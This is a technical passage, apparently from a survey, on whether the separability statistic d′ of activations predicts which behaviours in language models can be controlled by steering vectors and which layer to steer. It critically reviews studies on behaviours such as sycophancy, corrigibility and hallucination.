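| Example | d′ | AUROC predicted from d′ | Actual AUROC | d′_b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviations of 1 and 5 | 0.28 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 1.9 |
| Exponential tails | 2 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 3.0 |
| 2% of positives far out | 1.2 | 0.80 | 1 | 10 |
| Half the positives among the negatives | 1.4 | 0.84 | 0.75 | 1.3 |
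| Positives on both sides of the negatives | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 4.8 |

Comparing d′ with AUROC reveals the outliers and the cluster of positives among the negatives. It doesn't reveal unequal spread or positives on both sides of the negatives, because both measures describe separation by a single threshold that moves along the line. In these two cases, only a plot or d′_b would show the problem.

Robust statistics help with outliers by replacing the mean with the median and the standard deviation with the interquartile range divided by 1.349, which equals the standard deviation for a normal distribution. In the example with 2% outliers, this gives a d′ of 9.9 instead of 1.2. They don't help with clusters, because when half the positive projections are at −1 and half at +3, the median is somewhere in the gap, and a single additional activation can shift it by more than a unit. They also leave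 the direction unchanged, so they can't correct one that outliers have tilted.

d′_b requires an estimate of the best possible accuracy. Das and Geisler provide software that fits a normal distribution to each set and computes d′_b from the fitted curves. This works well for unequal spread but not for outliers, where the fitted curves give 3.2 instead of 10. Their test of the normal model, which compares error rates at shifted boundaries, can show which set is at fault. In one of their examples, only the hit rates disagreed with the model, which correctly identified the set that wasn't normal.

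Another way to estimate d′_b is to count the errors a flexible classifier makes on held-out activations. If it makes none, d′_b is infinite, as it is in another of Das and Geisler's examples, with uniform distributions from 0 to 3 and from 4 to 7. d′_b is therefore most useful when d′ is low. For well-separated sets, it reaches its maximum, as AUROC does, so it can't replace d′.

### Why d′ may be low

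If the plots look normal and the two sets simply overlap, the low d′ could have any of the causes proposed for unreliable steering. Braun and colleagues suggest that steering is unreliable when the model doesn't represent the behaviour along one coherent direction. Tan and colleagues give three possible reasons why some behaviours are hard to steer: the dataset is too small or of poor quality, the model has no linear representation of the behaviour, or the model represents as several behaviours what the researchers regard as one.

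Wrong labels lower d′, and the effect is easy to underestimate. If a share q of each set belongs in the other, the difference between the means shrinks to 1 − 2q times its true value, and the mislabelled activations add variance within each set.

| Labels that are wrong | True d′ of 10 | True d′ of 2 | Highest possible d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 | 2 | no limit |
| 5% | 3.8 | 1.7 | 4.1 |
| 10% | 2.5 | 1.4 | 2.7 |
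| 20% | 1.5 | 0.9 | 1.5 |

The last column assumes that correctly labelled activations don't vary at all. With 10% wrong labels in each set, d′ can't exceed 2.7 however clearly the model represents the behaviour. A language model wrote most of the questions in Tan and colleagues' datasets, so labelling errors are quite possible. The simplest check is to read the positive examples with the lowest κ and the negative examples with the highest. If many show the opposite of their label, the labels are at fault.

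Several directions lower d′ in a different way. Suppose a behaviour has k equally common variants, and each shifts activations by D standard deviations along its own direction, at right angles to the others. The mean shift is only D/√k long, and every variant has the same projection on it, so

d′ = D/√k

With nine variants and a D of 6, each variant alone has a d′ of 6, but together they have a d′ of 2. The histogram shows no clusters, because all nine coincide on the line. LDA doesn't help either. The variants don't differ from one another along the difference of means, so LDA chooses that same direction. But a nonlinear classifier that checks each of the nine directions separately would be more than 99% accurate, compared with 84% on the difference-of-means line.

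One direction is probably enough to represent some concepts but not others. *Sweep Less, Steer More* cites Wollschläger and colleagues (2025), who found that refusal occupies a multidimensional cone instead of a single direction. *Conceptors for Semantic Steering* also treats concepts as multidimensional volumes, but it mentions that Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) found that differences of means recover emotion concepts in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 as single directions.

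Mixing prompt formats may shorten the average vector, because vectors from different formats can point in different directions, and may also add spread along the line. Braun tested seven prompt types and found that steering worked well or badly for largely the same behaviours whichever type he used to build the vector. He concludes that the problem lies mainly in how the model represents the behaviour, and that better training data can't fix it. The comparison only partly supports this, because all seven types used the same underlying questions, so wrong labels or a mixture of sub-behaviours would have affected all of them.

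Poor separation can also result from recording at the wrong layer. In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, the PCA plots for refusal in Llama 2 7B Chat show the two classes separating suddenly between layers 9 and 10. For the behaviours in that paper, this separation appeared about a third of the way through the model. A researcher who recorded one layer too early could mistake a well-represented behaviour for a poorly represented one.

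The checks in the table distinguish these causes.

| Possible cause | Check | Result that supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling error | Bootstrap over held-out pairs | The interval includes much higher values |
| Wrong layer or token | d′ at other layers and token positions | d′ is much higher elsewhere |
| Wrong labels | Read examples on the wrong side of the midpoint | Many contradict their label |
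| Mixed prompts | d′ within each format, topic or answer letter | d′ is higher within the groups |
| Large differences between questions | Directional agreement | The pairs agree although the sets overlap |
| Noise along the difference-of-means line | Held-out d′ on the LDA direction | d′ is much higher there |
| Several directions | A separate steering vector for each variant | Each has a high d′, and the vectors have low cosine similarity |
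| Curved representation | Nonlinear classifier on held-out pairs | It succeeds where linear ones fail |
| Weak representation | All of the above | None finds a clear separation |

In-sample d′ is more inflated in smaller groups, so splitting a dataset can raise d′ without improving the real separation. Dividing 250 pairs into five topics, for example, could double d′ in each topic through this inflation alone. Only d′ measured on held-out data can show whether the split helped.

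Weak representation is the hardest explanation to establish because it depends on every other check failing. A nonlinear classifier may fail only because it had too few training examples. The case for weak representation is stronger if the same classifier, trained on the same number of pairs, succeeds on other behaviours in the same model.

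## Predicting which behaviours can be steered

Early work on steering vectors mostly reported average effects. In 2024, Tan and colleagues looked at individual questions and found that the averages hid many failures. They tested steering on 40 datasets with two models, Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat. Several steering vectors had the opposite of the intended effect on almost half the questions.

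Largely the same behaviours were hard to steer in both models. The steerability scores for the two models had a rank correlation of 0.77, even though the models differ in size, architecture and training data. Tan and colleagues concluded that steerability is mostly a property of the dataset. If so, a measurement on the activations from that dataset might predict a failure before anyone steers the model.

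### The steerability score

A logit is the raw score a model gives to a possible next token before it converts the scores into probabilities. Tan and colleagues measure a model's leaning towards the behaviour by the logit difference:

m = logit(positive answer) − logit(negative answer)

The quantity m is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the positive answer's probability to the negative answer's. At m = 0 the answers are equally likely, and at m = 1 the positive answer is about 2.7 times as likely as the negative one.

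They average m over the test questions at seven steering strengths, from −1.5 to 1.5. A negative strength subtracts the steering vector. They then fit a straight line to the seven averages, and its slope is the steerability score. Here is an invented example for myopic reward:

| Steering strength λ | −1.5 | −1 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean logit difference | −2.8 | −2.1 | −1.2 | −0.5 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 1.7 |

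Because the strengths are symmetric around zero, the least-squares slope is the sum of λ · m divided by the sum of λ², which gives 10.65/7 = 1.52. Each additional unit of strength therefore multiplies the odds of the impatient answer by about 4.6 (e^1.52). The score does not depend on how strongly the model preferred the impatient answer before steering.

The slope of the averages equals the average of the slopes for individual questions. A score of 1 could mean that every question has a slope of 1, or that two thirds have a slope of 2 and one third a slope of −1. A dependable steering vector can therefore have the same score as one that often has the opposite of the intended effect.

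### Wrong-way examples in 36 datasets

Braun and colleagues used 36 of these multiple-choice datasets, on topics such as religion, politics and an AI's attitude to being shut down. For each, they computed a steering vector from 250 examples at layer 13 of Llama-2-7B-Chat and tested it on 500 other examples with no answer filled in.

Every test question was run with and without the steering vector, at a strength of 1. The effect size is the change in the logit difference. Reliability is measured by the share of examples for which this change is negative, called anti-steerable examples. About a third of all examples were anti-steerable, and the share ranged from 3% to 50% across datasets.

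Braun gives a breakdown for vectors built from seven types of training prompt. The ranges in the table are across these prompt types.

| Datasets | Mean change in logit difference | Wrong-way examples |
|---|---|---|
| Six most steerable | 2.12 to 3.15 | 9.5% to 22.5% |
| All 36 | positive for every prompt type | 29% to 43% |
| Six least steerable | negative for some prompt types | about half |

In the most steerable group, the average change multiplies the odds of the positive answer by 8 to 23, but at least one example in eleven moves the wrong way. In the least steerable group, the direction of the change is close to random.

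The model's answer can stay the same in a wrong-way example. A fall in the logit difference from 3 to 2.9 counts as much as a fall from 3 to −1, although the model still strongly favours the positive answer at 2.9.

### What d′ predicted

Braun computed d′ for each dataset along the difference-of-means line and compared it with three measures of steering. Datasets with a higher d′ had a better steerability rank, a larger mean effect and fewer examples that steering shifted in the wrong direction. All three rank correlations were statistically significant.

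In his plots, separation is only slightly lower in the second nine datasets than in the nine most steerable ones, and the overlap begins in the third nine.

Directional agreement, the average cosine similarity between the steering vector and the differences within pairs, predicted the same three measures. Braun also found that, for the more steerable datasets, fewer pairs were enough to produce a vector close to the one from all 500. A researcher whose steering vector still changes a lot after 100 pairs therefore has some reason to expect poor steering.

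These results suggest that a behaviour with a d′ of 5 is a better candidate for steering than one with a d′ of 1, but neither work proposes a threshold above which steering is reliable.

### One shift for every question

Braun explains the results by the simplicity of the method. An ideal intervention would turn each negative activation into the one that represents the behaviour, and the required change could differ from question to question. A steering vector adds the same change everywhere:

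a → a + λs

Steering with an average direction works if a single direction describes the behaviour well. If different questions require different directions, their average is a poor substitute for any of them. A more flexible method could fit each question better, but it would also be more likely to overfit the training data.

For one shift to suit most questions, the differences within pairs should have similar directions and lengths. Braun found the lengths varied by about the same relative amount in steerable and unsteerable datasets, but the directions agreed much less in the unsteerable ones. He therefore attributes unreliable steering mainly to inconsistent directions.

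Even in the most steerable datasets, the difference between the two activations of a pair is typically about twice as long as the steering vector. Subtracting the vector therefore leaves about 1 − 1/2² = 75% of the mean squared length, so a successful vector still does not account for most of the change. Much of that change may be irrelevant, such as the difference between the letters A and B. The vector needs to capture the part that later layers use to choose an answer.

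### Where wrong-way effects come from

The link between d′ and steering seems intuitive because a constant shift carries more activations across the midpoint when the positive and negative sets are well separated. If both sets are normally distributed with a d′ of 5, adding the steering vector once raises the share of negative activations on the positive side from 0.6% to 99.4%. With a d′ of 0.5, the share rises only from 40% to 60%.

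But this cannot explain why some examples move the wrong way. Adding s moves every activation forward along the line by exactly the same distance, whatever d′ is. The reversal has to arise in the later layers. For a small shift, the effect on one question is approximately

change in m ≈ λ g · s

where g is the gradient, the direction in which that question's logit difference rises fastest. The effect is negative when g points away from s. d′ contains no information about g, so it can predict wrong-way examples only if poor separation tends to occur together with inconsistent gradients.

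Answer letters may be one reason for both. If a steering vector raises the logit difference by b because of the behaviour but also favours the letter A by t, the change is b + t when the positive answer is A and b − t when it is B. With b = 0.3 and t = 0.8, the changes are 1.1 and −0.5, so half the examples move the wrong way even though the average effect is positive. With b = 2.5 and the same t, the changes are 3.3 and 1.7, so every example moves the right way.

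This fits the finding by Tan and colleagues that models were easier to steer when the positive answer had a particular label. The labels explained much of the variation in some datasets, but most of it remained unexplained in others. Braun regards the label effect as one case of a general problem, in which the training differences point in different directions. A researcher could distinguish these explanations by measuring d′ and the wrong-way share within each answer label. If the two are no longer related within each label, the labels were responsible for the relationship.

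### A test with different prompts

If inconsistent training directions cause unreliable steering, making the directions more consistent should make steering more reliable. Comparing Braun's seven prompt types comes close to testing this, because some add an instruction and some leave out the answer letter.

Instructions made the training differences much more consistent. Braun reports how closely steering vectors from small samples agree, and the change is dramatic for the dataset ranked 34th of 36 in steerability:

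| Training prompt | Agreement (cosine similarity) |
|---|---|
| Answer letter only | 0.19 |
| Instruction and answer letter | 0.68 |
| Instruction only | 0.99 |

Steering did not become more reliable, and no prompt type clearly outperformed the others. The original prompts also include exceptions, as the datasets ranked 29th and 32nd had agreements of 0.87 and 0.90, about as high as those of the best five.

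Braun suggests that each prompt type gives a different linear approximation of the same behaviour. The consistent direction may instead mostly represent the instruction, since every positive example contains the same one. In either case, consistent training differences are not enough for reliable steering. Directional agreement, and probably d′, can predict steerability only among datasets with the same prompt format.

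Braun tested all the vectors on the same plain questions, which he notes may favour vectors from training prompts in that format. He also did not report whether d′ rose along with directional agreement.

The same experiment shows that a dataset's d′ has limited use for predicting how steering affects individual questions. For many pairs of prompt types, the steering effects correlated above 0.8 across datasets. Across individual questions, the correlations were much more mixed, and the effects of vectors from five worked examples often correlated negatively with those of the others. The questions on which steering fails therefore depend partly on the vector, even when the overall success rate does not.

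### Other reasons for the correlation

It is unclear whether d′ or directional agreement better predicts steerability, because the two are correlated. Suppose each had a correlation of 0.7 with steerability and 0.8 with the other. The correlation between d′ and steerability after accounting for directional agreement would be only 0.33, which is barely distinguishable from zero with 36 datasets.

If variation between questions shifts both activations in a pair equally, it lowers d′ but cancels when one activation is subtracted from the other, so it changes neither the steering vector nor the vector's effect on a given test question. A low d′ is therefore a warning sign that steering may fail, but it does not itself cause failure.

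Part of the correlation between d′ and effect size may simply reflect the length of the steering vectors. Braun and colleagues add each vector at its original length. If a vector were twice as long and the spread stayed the same, d′ would double, and so would the steering effect if the model responded roughly linearly. By their figures, the vectors for the most steerable datasets are about twice as long, relative to the differences within pairs, as those for the least steerable ones. The wrong-way share is better evidence because lengthening a vector does not change the sign of a linear response. Researchers could remove the effect of length by giving all vectors the same length before testing them.

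Finally, the 36 datasets are not all independent, because some test similar behaviours. Three concern an AI's willingness to coordinate with copies of itself, other versions or other AIs, and three more concern belief in Christianity, Hinduism or Islam. Some datasets use the answers A and B and others use Yes and No, so a difference between these formats could also produce a correlation. All the results come from one layer of one model released in 2023.

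### Separation and steerability in newer models

Bhattarai and Alhanai's follow-up is the broadest of those discussed here. They tested six instruction-tuned models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families on 38 datasets, of which 26 concern personality and attitudes, five truthfulness and seven safety. They used half of each dataset to build the steering vector and measure separation, and the other half to measure the steerability score.

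They did not test d′ but their signal-to-noise ratio (SNR), which counts the variance in all dimensions, not just along the line. The two are related by

SNR = (d′² / 2) · (variance along the line / variance in all dimensions)

If the last fraction is similar for all datasets, SNR and d′ rank the datasets in the same order. Otherwise, the results may not hold for d′.

The table shows correlations with steerability over all combinations of dataset and layer. Each cell gives the Pearson correlation, which measures a straight-line relationship, and then the rank correlation.

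| Model | SNR | Directional agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 14B | 0.77 / 0.68 | 0.70 / 0.69 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 0.81 / 0.74 | 0.78 / 0.75 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.82 / 0.65 | 0.81 / 0.66 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.81 / 0.79 | 0.82 / 0.81 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.69 / 0.62 | 0.63 / 0.64 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.75 / 0.68 | 0.68 / 0.73 |

SNR has the highest Pearson correlation in five of the six models, but directional agreement has a higher rank correlation than SNR in all six, by 0.01 to 0.05. Bhattarai and Alhanai call SNR the best predictor, which only the Pearson correlations support. The two measures are about equally good for deciding which behaviours to try first.

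Steerability also varies between layers, which could create a correlation even if separation did not predict which behaviours can be steered. After removing the average differences between layers, the correlations for SNR across all models were still 0.74 and 0.72. This is good evidence that the relationship found in Llama 2 also exists in newer models.

The precision of these figures is less certain. For SNR in Llama 3.1 8B, the published 95% interval for the Pearson correlation runs from 0.65 to 0.74. An interval this narrow probably comes from counting every combination of dataset and layer as independent, although neighbouring layers have similar activations. If only the 38 datasets were counted as independent, a correlation of 0.69 would have an interval of about 0.48 to 0.83.

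Vector length is also related to steerability in these models. For the personality datasets, Bhattarai and Alhanai correlated steerability with squared length alone. The rank correlation was 0.74 in Gemma 3 12B, compared with 0.79 for SNR, and 0.62 for both measures in Qwen 3 4B. In the two Llama models, it was only 0.49 and 0.44, compared with 0.70 and 0.63 for SNR. Dividing squared length by the spread, as SNR does, therefore improved the correlation much more in the Llama models than in the other two.

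To explain why separation predicts steering, Bhattarai and Alhanai generated artificial activations with a known behaviour direction and many unrelated features as noise. Over 6,000 runs, SNR had a rank correlation of 0.91 with the cosine similarity between the estimated and true directions. They infer that separation predicts steerability because it reflects how closely the steering vector matches the true direction.

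Most of that correlation follows from the arithmetic of averages. If the positive and negative examples are independent and there are n of each, the cosine similarity π is given approximately by

π² ≈ 1 − 1 / (n · SNR)

With 400 examples of each kind, as in the simulation, an SNR of 0.005 gives a π of 0.71, and an SNR of 0.05 gives 0.97. The simulation does not include a language model or steering, so it cannot show that a model uses the recovered direction. Sampling noise is also unlikely to explain most of the steering failures in Llama 2, because 150 pairs were enough for a stable vector in most datasets.

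Both this study and the earlier ones measure steering by the logits of multiple-choice answers. Bhattarai and Alhanai point out that stronger separation could be associated with both better steerability and less fluent text, which their experiments would not reveal.

*Look Before You Steer* (2026) reports a related result for sparse autoencoders, networks that break activations down into many features, each with its own direction. Features whose direction was close to another feature's tended to be less steerable. The strongest rank correlation was −0.49, at layer 20 of a model with 9 billion parameters. This closeness can be measured without positive and negative examples, so it could complement d′ when a steering vector comes from a sparse autoencoder feature.

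## Choosing a layer and judging single outputs

Someone who has decided which behaviour to steer still has to choose a layer and a strength. People usually do this with a sweep, steering at every layer with several strengths, measuring the results and keeping the best combination. Bhattarai and Alhanai's correlations can't show whether d′ could replace this sweep, because they pool all behaviours and layers instead of comparing the layers for one behaviour.

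Hundia, Agrawal, Goyal and Wiegreffe first tried using d′ to choose the layer in *Predictable Steering*, a paper for the 2026 machine learning conference ICML. They used one model and only multiple-choice questions. *Sweep Less, Steer More*, their later paper, covers three models and adds free-text answers.

### The sweep and the shortcut

The three models are Gemma-2-9B-IT, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3.5-9B. The five behaviours are myopic reward, survival instinct, corrigibility (accepting correction or shutdown), sycophancy (agreeing with the user whatever the facts) and hallucination (inventing an answer instead of rejecting a false premise). This gives 15 combinations of model and behaviour.

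The full sweep covers layers 10 to 31 and the strengths 1, 2, 3, 5 and 10. That is 22 · 5 = 110 steered runs for each combination. The shortcut has four steps:

1. Compute the steering vector and d′ at all 22 layers from the same 300 training examples.
2. Keep the layer with the highest d′ (top-1) or the three layers with the highest d′ (top-3).
3. Steer at each of these layers with all five strengths on 50 validation questions.
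4. Take the layer and strength with the highest validation accuracy and measure accuracy on 50 test questions.

Accuracy here is the share of questions where the model picks the answer that shows the behaviour. Top-1 takes 5 runs and top-3 takes 15, which are 95% and 86% fewer than the full sweep.

Both top-1 and top-3 still need validation questions to choose the strength, because d′ gives no information about it. Top-3 also uses them to choose among its three layers, because the layer with the highest d′ doesn't always steer best. Some of top-3's advantage over top-1 therefore comes from trying more layers, and would appear even if the extra layers were random.

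### Results for multiple-choice questions

The researchers measure how much of the possible improvement the shortcut recovers:

recovered share = (accuracy at the chosen layer − unsteered accuracy) / (accuracy at the best layer − unsteered accuracy)

The best layer is the one with the highest validation accuracy in the full sweep. For myopic reward in Gemma, steering at the layer with the highest d′ raised accuracy from 0.24 to 0.98. The full sweep also reached 0.98, so choosing the layer by d′ gave the same accuracy with 5 runs instead of 110.

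Choosing the layer by d′ worked less well for hallucination in Gemma. Accuracy rose from 0.32 to 0.72 with top-1 selection and to 0.76 with top-3, but the best layer reached 0.96. Top-1 therefore recovered 63% of the possible gain (0.40/0.64), and top-3 recovered 69% (0.44/0.64). A researcher who used only d′ would have concluded that steering fails on about a quarter of the questions, although it fails on 4% at the best layer.

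The table gives the recovered share for every combination, calculated from the published accuracies.

| Behaviour (top-1 / top-3) | Gemma | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic reward | 100% / 100% | 56% / 75% | 97% / 97% |
| Corrigibility | 83% / 83% | 100% / 100% | 79% / 90% |
| Hallucination | 63% / 69% | 27% / 68% | 53% / 100% |
| Survival instinct | 75% / 75% | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% |
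| Sycophancy | 92% / 100% | −200% / −200% | 100% / 100% |

The medians are 83% for top-1 and 97% for top-3. Top-1 found a layer as good as the best one in five of the 15 combinations, and recovered less than two thirds of the gain in another five.

The −200% for sycophancy in Llama means very little. Llama already gave the sycophantic answer to 86% of the questions without steering. Steering at the best layer raised this to 88%, and steering at the chosen layers lowered it to 82%, so the ratio compares a loss of two questions with a gain of one. Medians suit data like these because one such ratio would distort an average.

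Small test sets limit the precision of all these figures. With 50 questions, one answer changes accuracy by 0.02, and an accuracy of 0.8 has a standard error of about 0.06. The median gap between the best layer and the chosen one was 0.04 (two questions) for top-1 and 0.02 (one question) for top-3. In most combinations, the test was too small to show a difference between the two layers. The gap of 12 questions for hallucination in Gemma is too large to attribute to chance.

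Across the 60 multiple-choice and free-text comparisons, top-1 never beat top-3 and top-3 never beat the best layer. This is puzzling because the researchers chose layers by validation accuracy and used the test set only for reporting. With such small sets, a layer that was slightly worse in validation should sometimes be slightly better on the test set. The pattern would be expected if test scores had influenced the choice of layer. That would not make d′ look better against the full sweep, which has more layers to choose from and so would benefit most, but it would exaggerate the advantage of top-3 over top-1.

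### Results for free text

For free-text answers, the researchers used 128 pairs for training, 32 for validation and 32 for testing. They had GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, score how strongly each answer showed the behaviour, then rescaled the scores to run from 0 to 1.

Strong steering can reduce a model's output to repetitive nonsense, which the judge may score as the behaviour. One answer from Gemma at strength 10 repeated one question over and over and still scored +3 for corrigibility on a scale from −5 to 5. The researchers therefore had GPT-4o-mini rate fluency as well, and accepted a combination of layer and strength only if at least 29 of the 32 answers were reasonably fluent.

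They repeated the experiment with activations from three token positions. The ranges of d′ show how the highest value at any layer varied across behaviours and models.

| Activations used | Highest d′ | Top-1 (median) | Top-3 (median) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice, answer token | 1.7–10.0 | 83% | 97% |
| Free text, mean over response tokens | 1.2–6.9 | 89% | 100% |
| Free text, last prompt token | 5.2–29.3 | 80% | 99% |
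| Free text, last response token | 0.9–4.0 | 33% | 90% |

Averaging over response tokens gave the best choice of layers, although d′ was far lower than at the last prompt token. So d′ is useful for ranking layers at one token position, but not for choosing the position.

The median of 33% for the last response token is a poor summary, because top-1 recovered at least 77% of the gain in seven combinations and at most a third in the other eight. For corrigibility, hallucination and sycophancy in Qwen, the highest d′ values were in layers 24 to 30, but steering worked best in layers 14 to 18. A vector added at layer 30 can affect only the few layers that follow, however well it separates the training activations.

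The other positions also had failures. For hallucination in Llama with the last prompt token, the score rose from 0.28 to 0.44 with top-1 and 0.60 with top-3, while the best layer reached 0.97. For survival instinct in Llama with the mean over response tokens, top-3 reached 0.50 and the best layer 0.76. With 32 answers whose scores have a standard deviation of 0.3, the standard error of the mean is about 0.05, so these gaps are probably real, but differences of a few hundredths could be noise.

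### Would another layer have done as well?

A recovered share of 83% is hard to judge without knowing what someone would recover without d′. *Sweep Less, Steer More* includes no comparison with a random layer, a fixed layer or another separability metric, in the main text or the appendices.

The comparison with random layers matters most for top-3, because the best of three layers drawn at random from 22 is, on average, about the sixth best overall and has a 56% chance of being among the best five. If steering works almost equally well at many layers, testing three random layers on a validation set would also recover most of the gain. However, the paper's plots show accuracy and d′ rising and falling together across layers for most behaviours, so choosing by d′ is probably better than choosing at random.

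A fixed layer would be harder to beat. In the multiple-choice experiments on Llama and Qwen, the best layers were all between 11 and 18, except for one at layer 20. Always steering near layer 14 might have worked about as well as using d′, and it would need no calculation. The paper's best example of a successful choice is in Gemma, which has 42 layers and had its highest d′ for myopic reward at layer 21. Picking the middle layer would have led to the same choice.

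*TopoSteer* compares the scatter ratio, LayerNavigator's version of Fisher's ratio, with choosing layers at random. The scatter ratio ranks layers in the same order as d′ when both are computed on the same projections. The experiment covered six personality traits and five models. The table shows the average probability, in per cent, of the answer that matches the trait when steering at one layer.

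| Model | Unsteered | Random layer | Highest scatter ratio | LayerNavigator | TopoSteer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B | 66.7 | 70.5 | 72.8 | 73.8 | 72.8 |
| Llama 8B | 77.6 | 80.0 | 79.7 | 81.3 | 83.4 |
| Qwen 3B | 64.3 | 63.9 | 61.1 | 64.3 | 64.9 |
| Qwen 7B | 85.2 | 85.6 | 85.9 | 85.6 | 85.8 |
| Qwen 32B | 82.7 | 83.1 | 82.8 | 83.4 | 83.2 |

Choosing a layer by the scatter ratio did better than choosing one at random in only two of the five models, and its average over all five was 76.5, against 76.6 for random layers. When the researchers steered at two or three layers at once, the scatter ratio did better than random choice in three of ten comparisons.

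This casts doubt on d′ but does not refute it. *TopoSteer* standardises every coordinate before computing the ratio, which changes the line and may change the ranking. It also steers at strength 1 throughout, whereas *Sweep Less, Steer More* tunes the strength for each layer, so a layer that needs a strength of 3 can still do well. *TopoSteer* also presents a competing method, so its researchers had little reason to make the scatter ratio look good.

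LayerNavigator adds directional agreement to the scatter ratio. It beat random layer selection in all five models, although only by 0.02 points in Qwen 7B. Combining d′ with directional agreement may therefore be a better way to choose layers than using d′ alone.

*TopoSteer* scores a layer by the length of the shortest network of lines that connects the differences of all pairs. The score rises when the pairs differ more from one another, which is almost the opposite of how d′ behaves. *TopoSteer* proves that if the two means stay fixed and the variation between examples grows, its score rises and the scatter ratio falls. The two methods can therefore rank layers in opposite orders, but only experiments can show which order is right. In one such case, conscientiousness in Qwen 3B, the scatter ratio and LayerNavigator both chose layers 21 to 23, and LayerNavigator's choice gave a probability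 of 52%. A version of *TopoSteer* that ignores the lengths of the differences chose layers 33 to 35 and reached 85%.

Researchers also use Fisher's ratio to choose layers for reading information from a model, where good separation is the goal. *When Answers Stray from Questions* (Yao, Feng and Xia, 2026) uses it to choose layers for detecting hallucinated answers. The highest-scoring layers tended to be neighbours with nearly the same content, so the method lowers a layer's score if its average direction resembles that of a layer already chosen. Top-3 selection by d′ could have the same problem, since three adjacent layers offer little protection if d′ peaks in the wrong part of the model. *From Execution to Education* (Zhang and Rayz, 2026) computes the ratio at every layer to find where two models best distinguish requests for harder programming tasks from requests for easier ones. The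 study didn't test steering at those layers, so the peaks are not evidence about where steering would work.

### Judging single outputs by the sign of κ

Each activation has its own κ, while d′ describes a whole dataset. Braun suggested that κ could indicate whether an output shows the behaviour. *Sweep Less, Steer More* tests the simplest version of this idea, in which a positive κ means the output shows the behaviour and a negative κ means it doesn't.

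The researchers steer the model at the layer with the highest d′ and save its output. They then run the model without steering on the question and the saved output, and compute κ from the new activation. They need this second run because adding the steering vector a single time raises κ by 2, so activations recorded during steering would mostly have a positive κ regardless of what the model wrote.

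To measure how well the sign of κ agrees with the actual behaviour, the researchers use the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC):

MCC = (TP · TN − FP · FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

TP is the number of outputs with a positive κ that show the behaviour, and FP is the number with a positive κ that don't. TN is the number of outputs with a negative κ that don't show the behaviour, and FN is the number with a negative κ that do. The coefficient is 1 for perfect agreement, about 0 for guessing and −1 if the sign is always wrong.

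Accuracy would be misleading here because successful steering puts most outputs in the same class. If 40 of 50 outputs show the behaviour, a check that always returns "yes" is 80% accurate but can't distinguish outputs that show the behaviour from those that don't. If κ is positive for 38 of those 40 outputs and negative for 9 of the other 10, the MCC is 340/414 = 0.82.

| Behaviour, multiple choice | Highest d′ in each model | MCC |
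|---|---|---|
| Myopic reward | 7.6–10.0 | 0.92 to 1.00 |
| Corrigibility | 5.0–6.0 | 0.95 to 1.00 |
| Hallucination | 5.0–6.0 | 0.96 to 1.00 |
| Survival instinct | 1.7–1.9 | 0.22 to 0.30 |
| Sycophancy | 2.0–2.5 | −0.07 to 0.11 |

One of the 1.00 values for corrigibility is an accuracy rather than an MCC, because every steered answer from Llama showed the behaviour and the MCC is undefined when all outputs belong to one class.

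The results are excellent for the three behaviours with a d′ of 5 or more, but poor for the other two, and worse than expected from their d′ values. For normal distributions with equal spread and equally many outputs of each kind, the MCC should be 2Φ(d′/2) − 1. This gives 0.60 to 0.79 for d′ values from 1.7 to 2.5, but the highest measured value was 0.30. If 80% of the outputs show the behaviour, the expected MCC at a d′ of 1.9 falls to about 0.57, still well above the measured values. The published d′ values are also in-sample and come from the best of 22 layers, so the true separation is probably smaller.

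With 50 outputs, guessing would produce an MCC between about −0.28 and 0.28 in 95% of tests. The three values for survival instinct are all near the upper end of that range, which suggests a weak signal. There is no sign of a signal for sycophancy.

Multiple choice is also an easy test for κ because the second run contains a question followed by an answer letter, exactly like the training inputs. It doesn't matter whether steering or the model's own preference produced the letter, so the test measures how well the separation carries over to new questions. Identifying the effect of steering on an individual answer would require comparing it with the unsteered answer to the same question. In practice, κ is useful for checking answers when nobody has marked which letter shows the behaviour.

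The method failed in free text. In 12 of the 45 combinations of model, behaviour and token position, every steered response showed the behaviour, so the researchers report accuracy instead of the MCC. In the other 33, the MCC ranged from −0.18 to 0.47. The researchers put chance level at roughly ±0.36 for about 30 responses. Only two of the 33 values lie outside that range, and guessing alone would produce one or two.

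The paper also gives values for the layers where steering worked best, and some are much higher. For myopic reward in Gemma with the mean over response tokens, the value is 0.16 at the layer with the highest d′ and 1.00 at the best layer for steering. But the mean behaviour score at the best layer for steering was also 1.00, so every response there must have shown the behaviour. The second value must therefore be an accuracy, and it doesn't show that κ separates good outputs from bad ones.

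The sign of κ also failed for the last prompt token, even though d′ in training was highest there, because the researchers had to apply a line derived from activations before the response to activations from its end. Free-text responses can also drift between topics and tones, and a single number has to summarise the whole response.

The threshold may be part of the problem. Several MCC values are exactly 0, the value common software returns when every κ has the same sign. In that case, the outputs could still be in the right order along the line, with the midpoint in the wrong place. AUROC would show this, but the paper doesn't report it.

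### Why the most readable layer may not be the best one to steer

Hallucination has a high d′ and a nearly perfect MCC, but the worst choice of layers in multiple choice, where top-1 recovered 63%, 27% and 53% of the possible gain in the three models. Survival instinct's activations overlap heavily and its MCC never exceeds 0.30, but top-1 recovered 75%, 100% and 100% of the possible gain.

Steering hallucination at the best layer in Gemma improved accuracy by 0.64, but that was not the layer where the behaviour is easiest to detect. This may be because separation continues to grow after the model has computed its answer. Adding a vector after that point would change the activations that record the answer, but not the answer itself.

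*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) found a wider gap between reading and steering in Gemma-2-2B. The prompts each had one correct next word, such as "Thursday" after "Monday, Tuesday, Wednesday,". A logistic-regression classifier was more than 93% accurate at all 26 layers, but steering at the early layers had no effect. On sequence prompts like this one, steering raised the target word's probability by 0.004 at the classifier's most accurate layer and by 0.350 at the best layer for steering.

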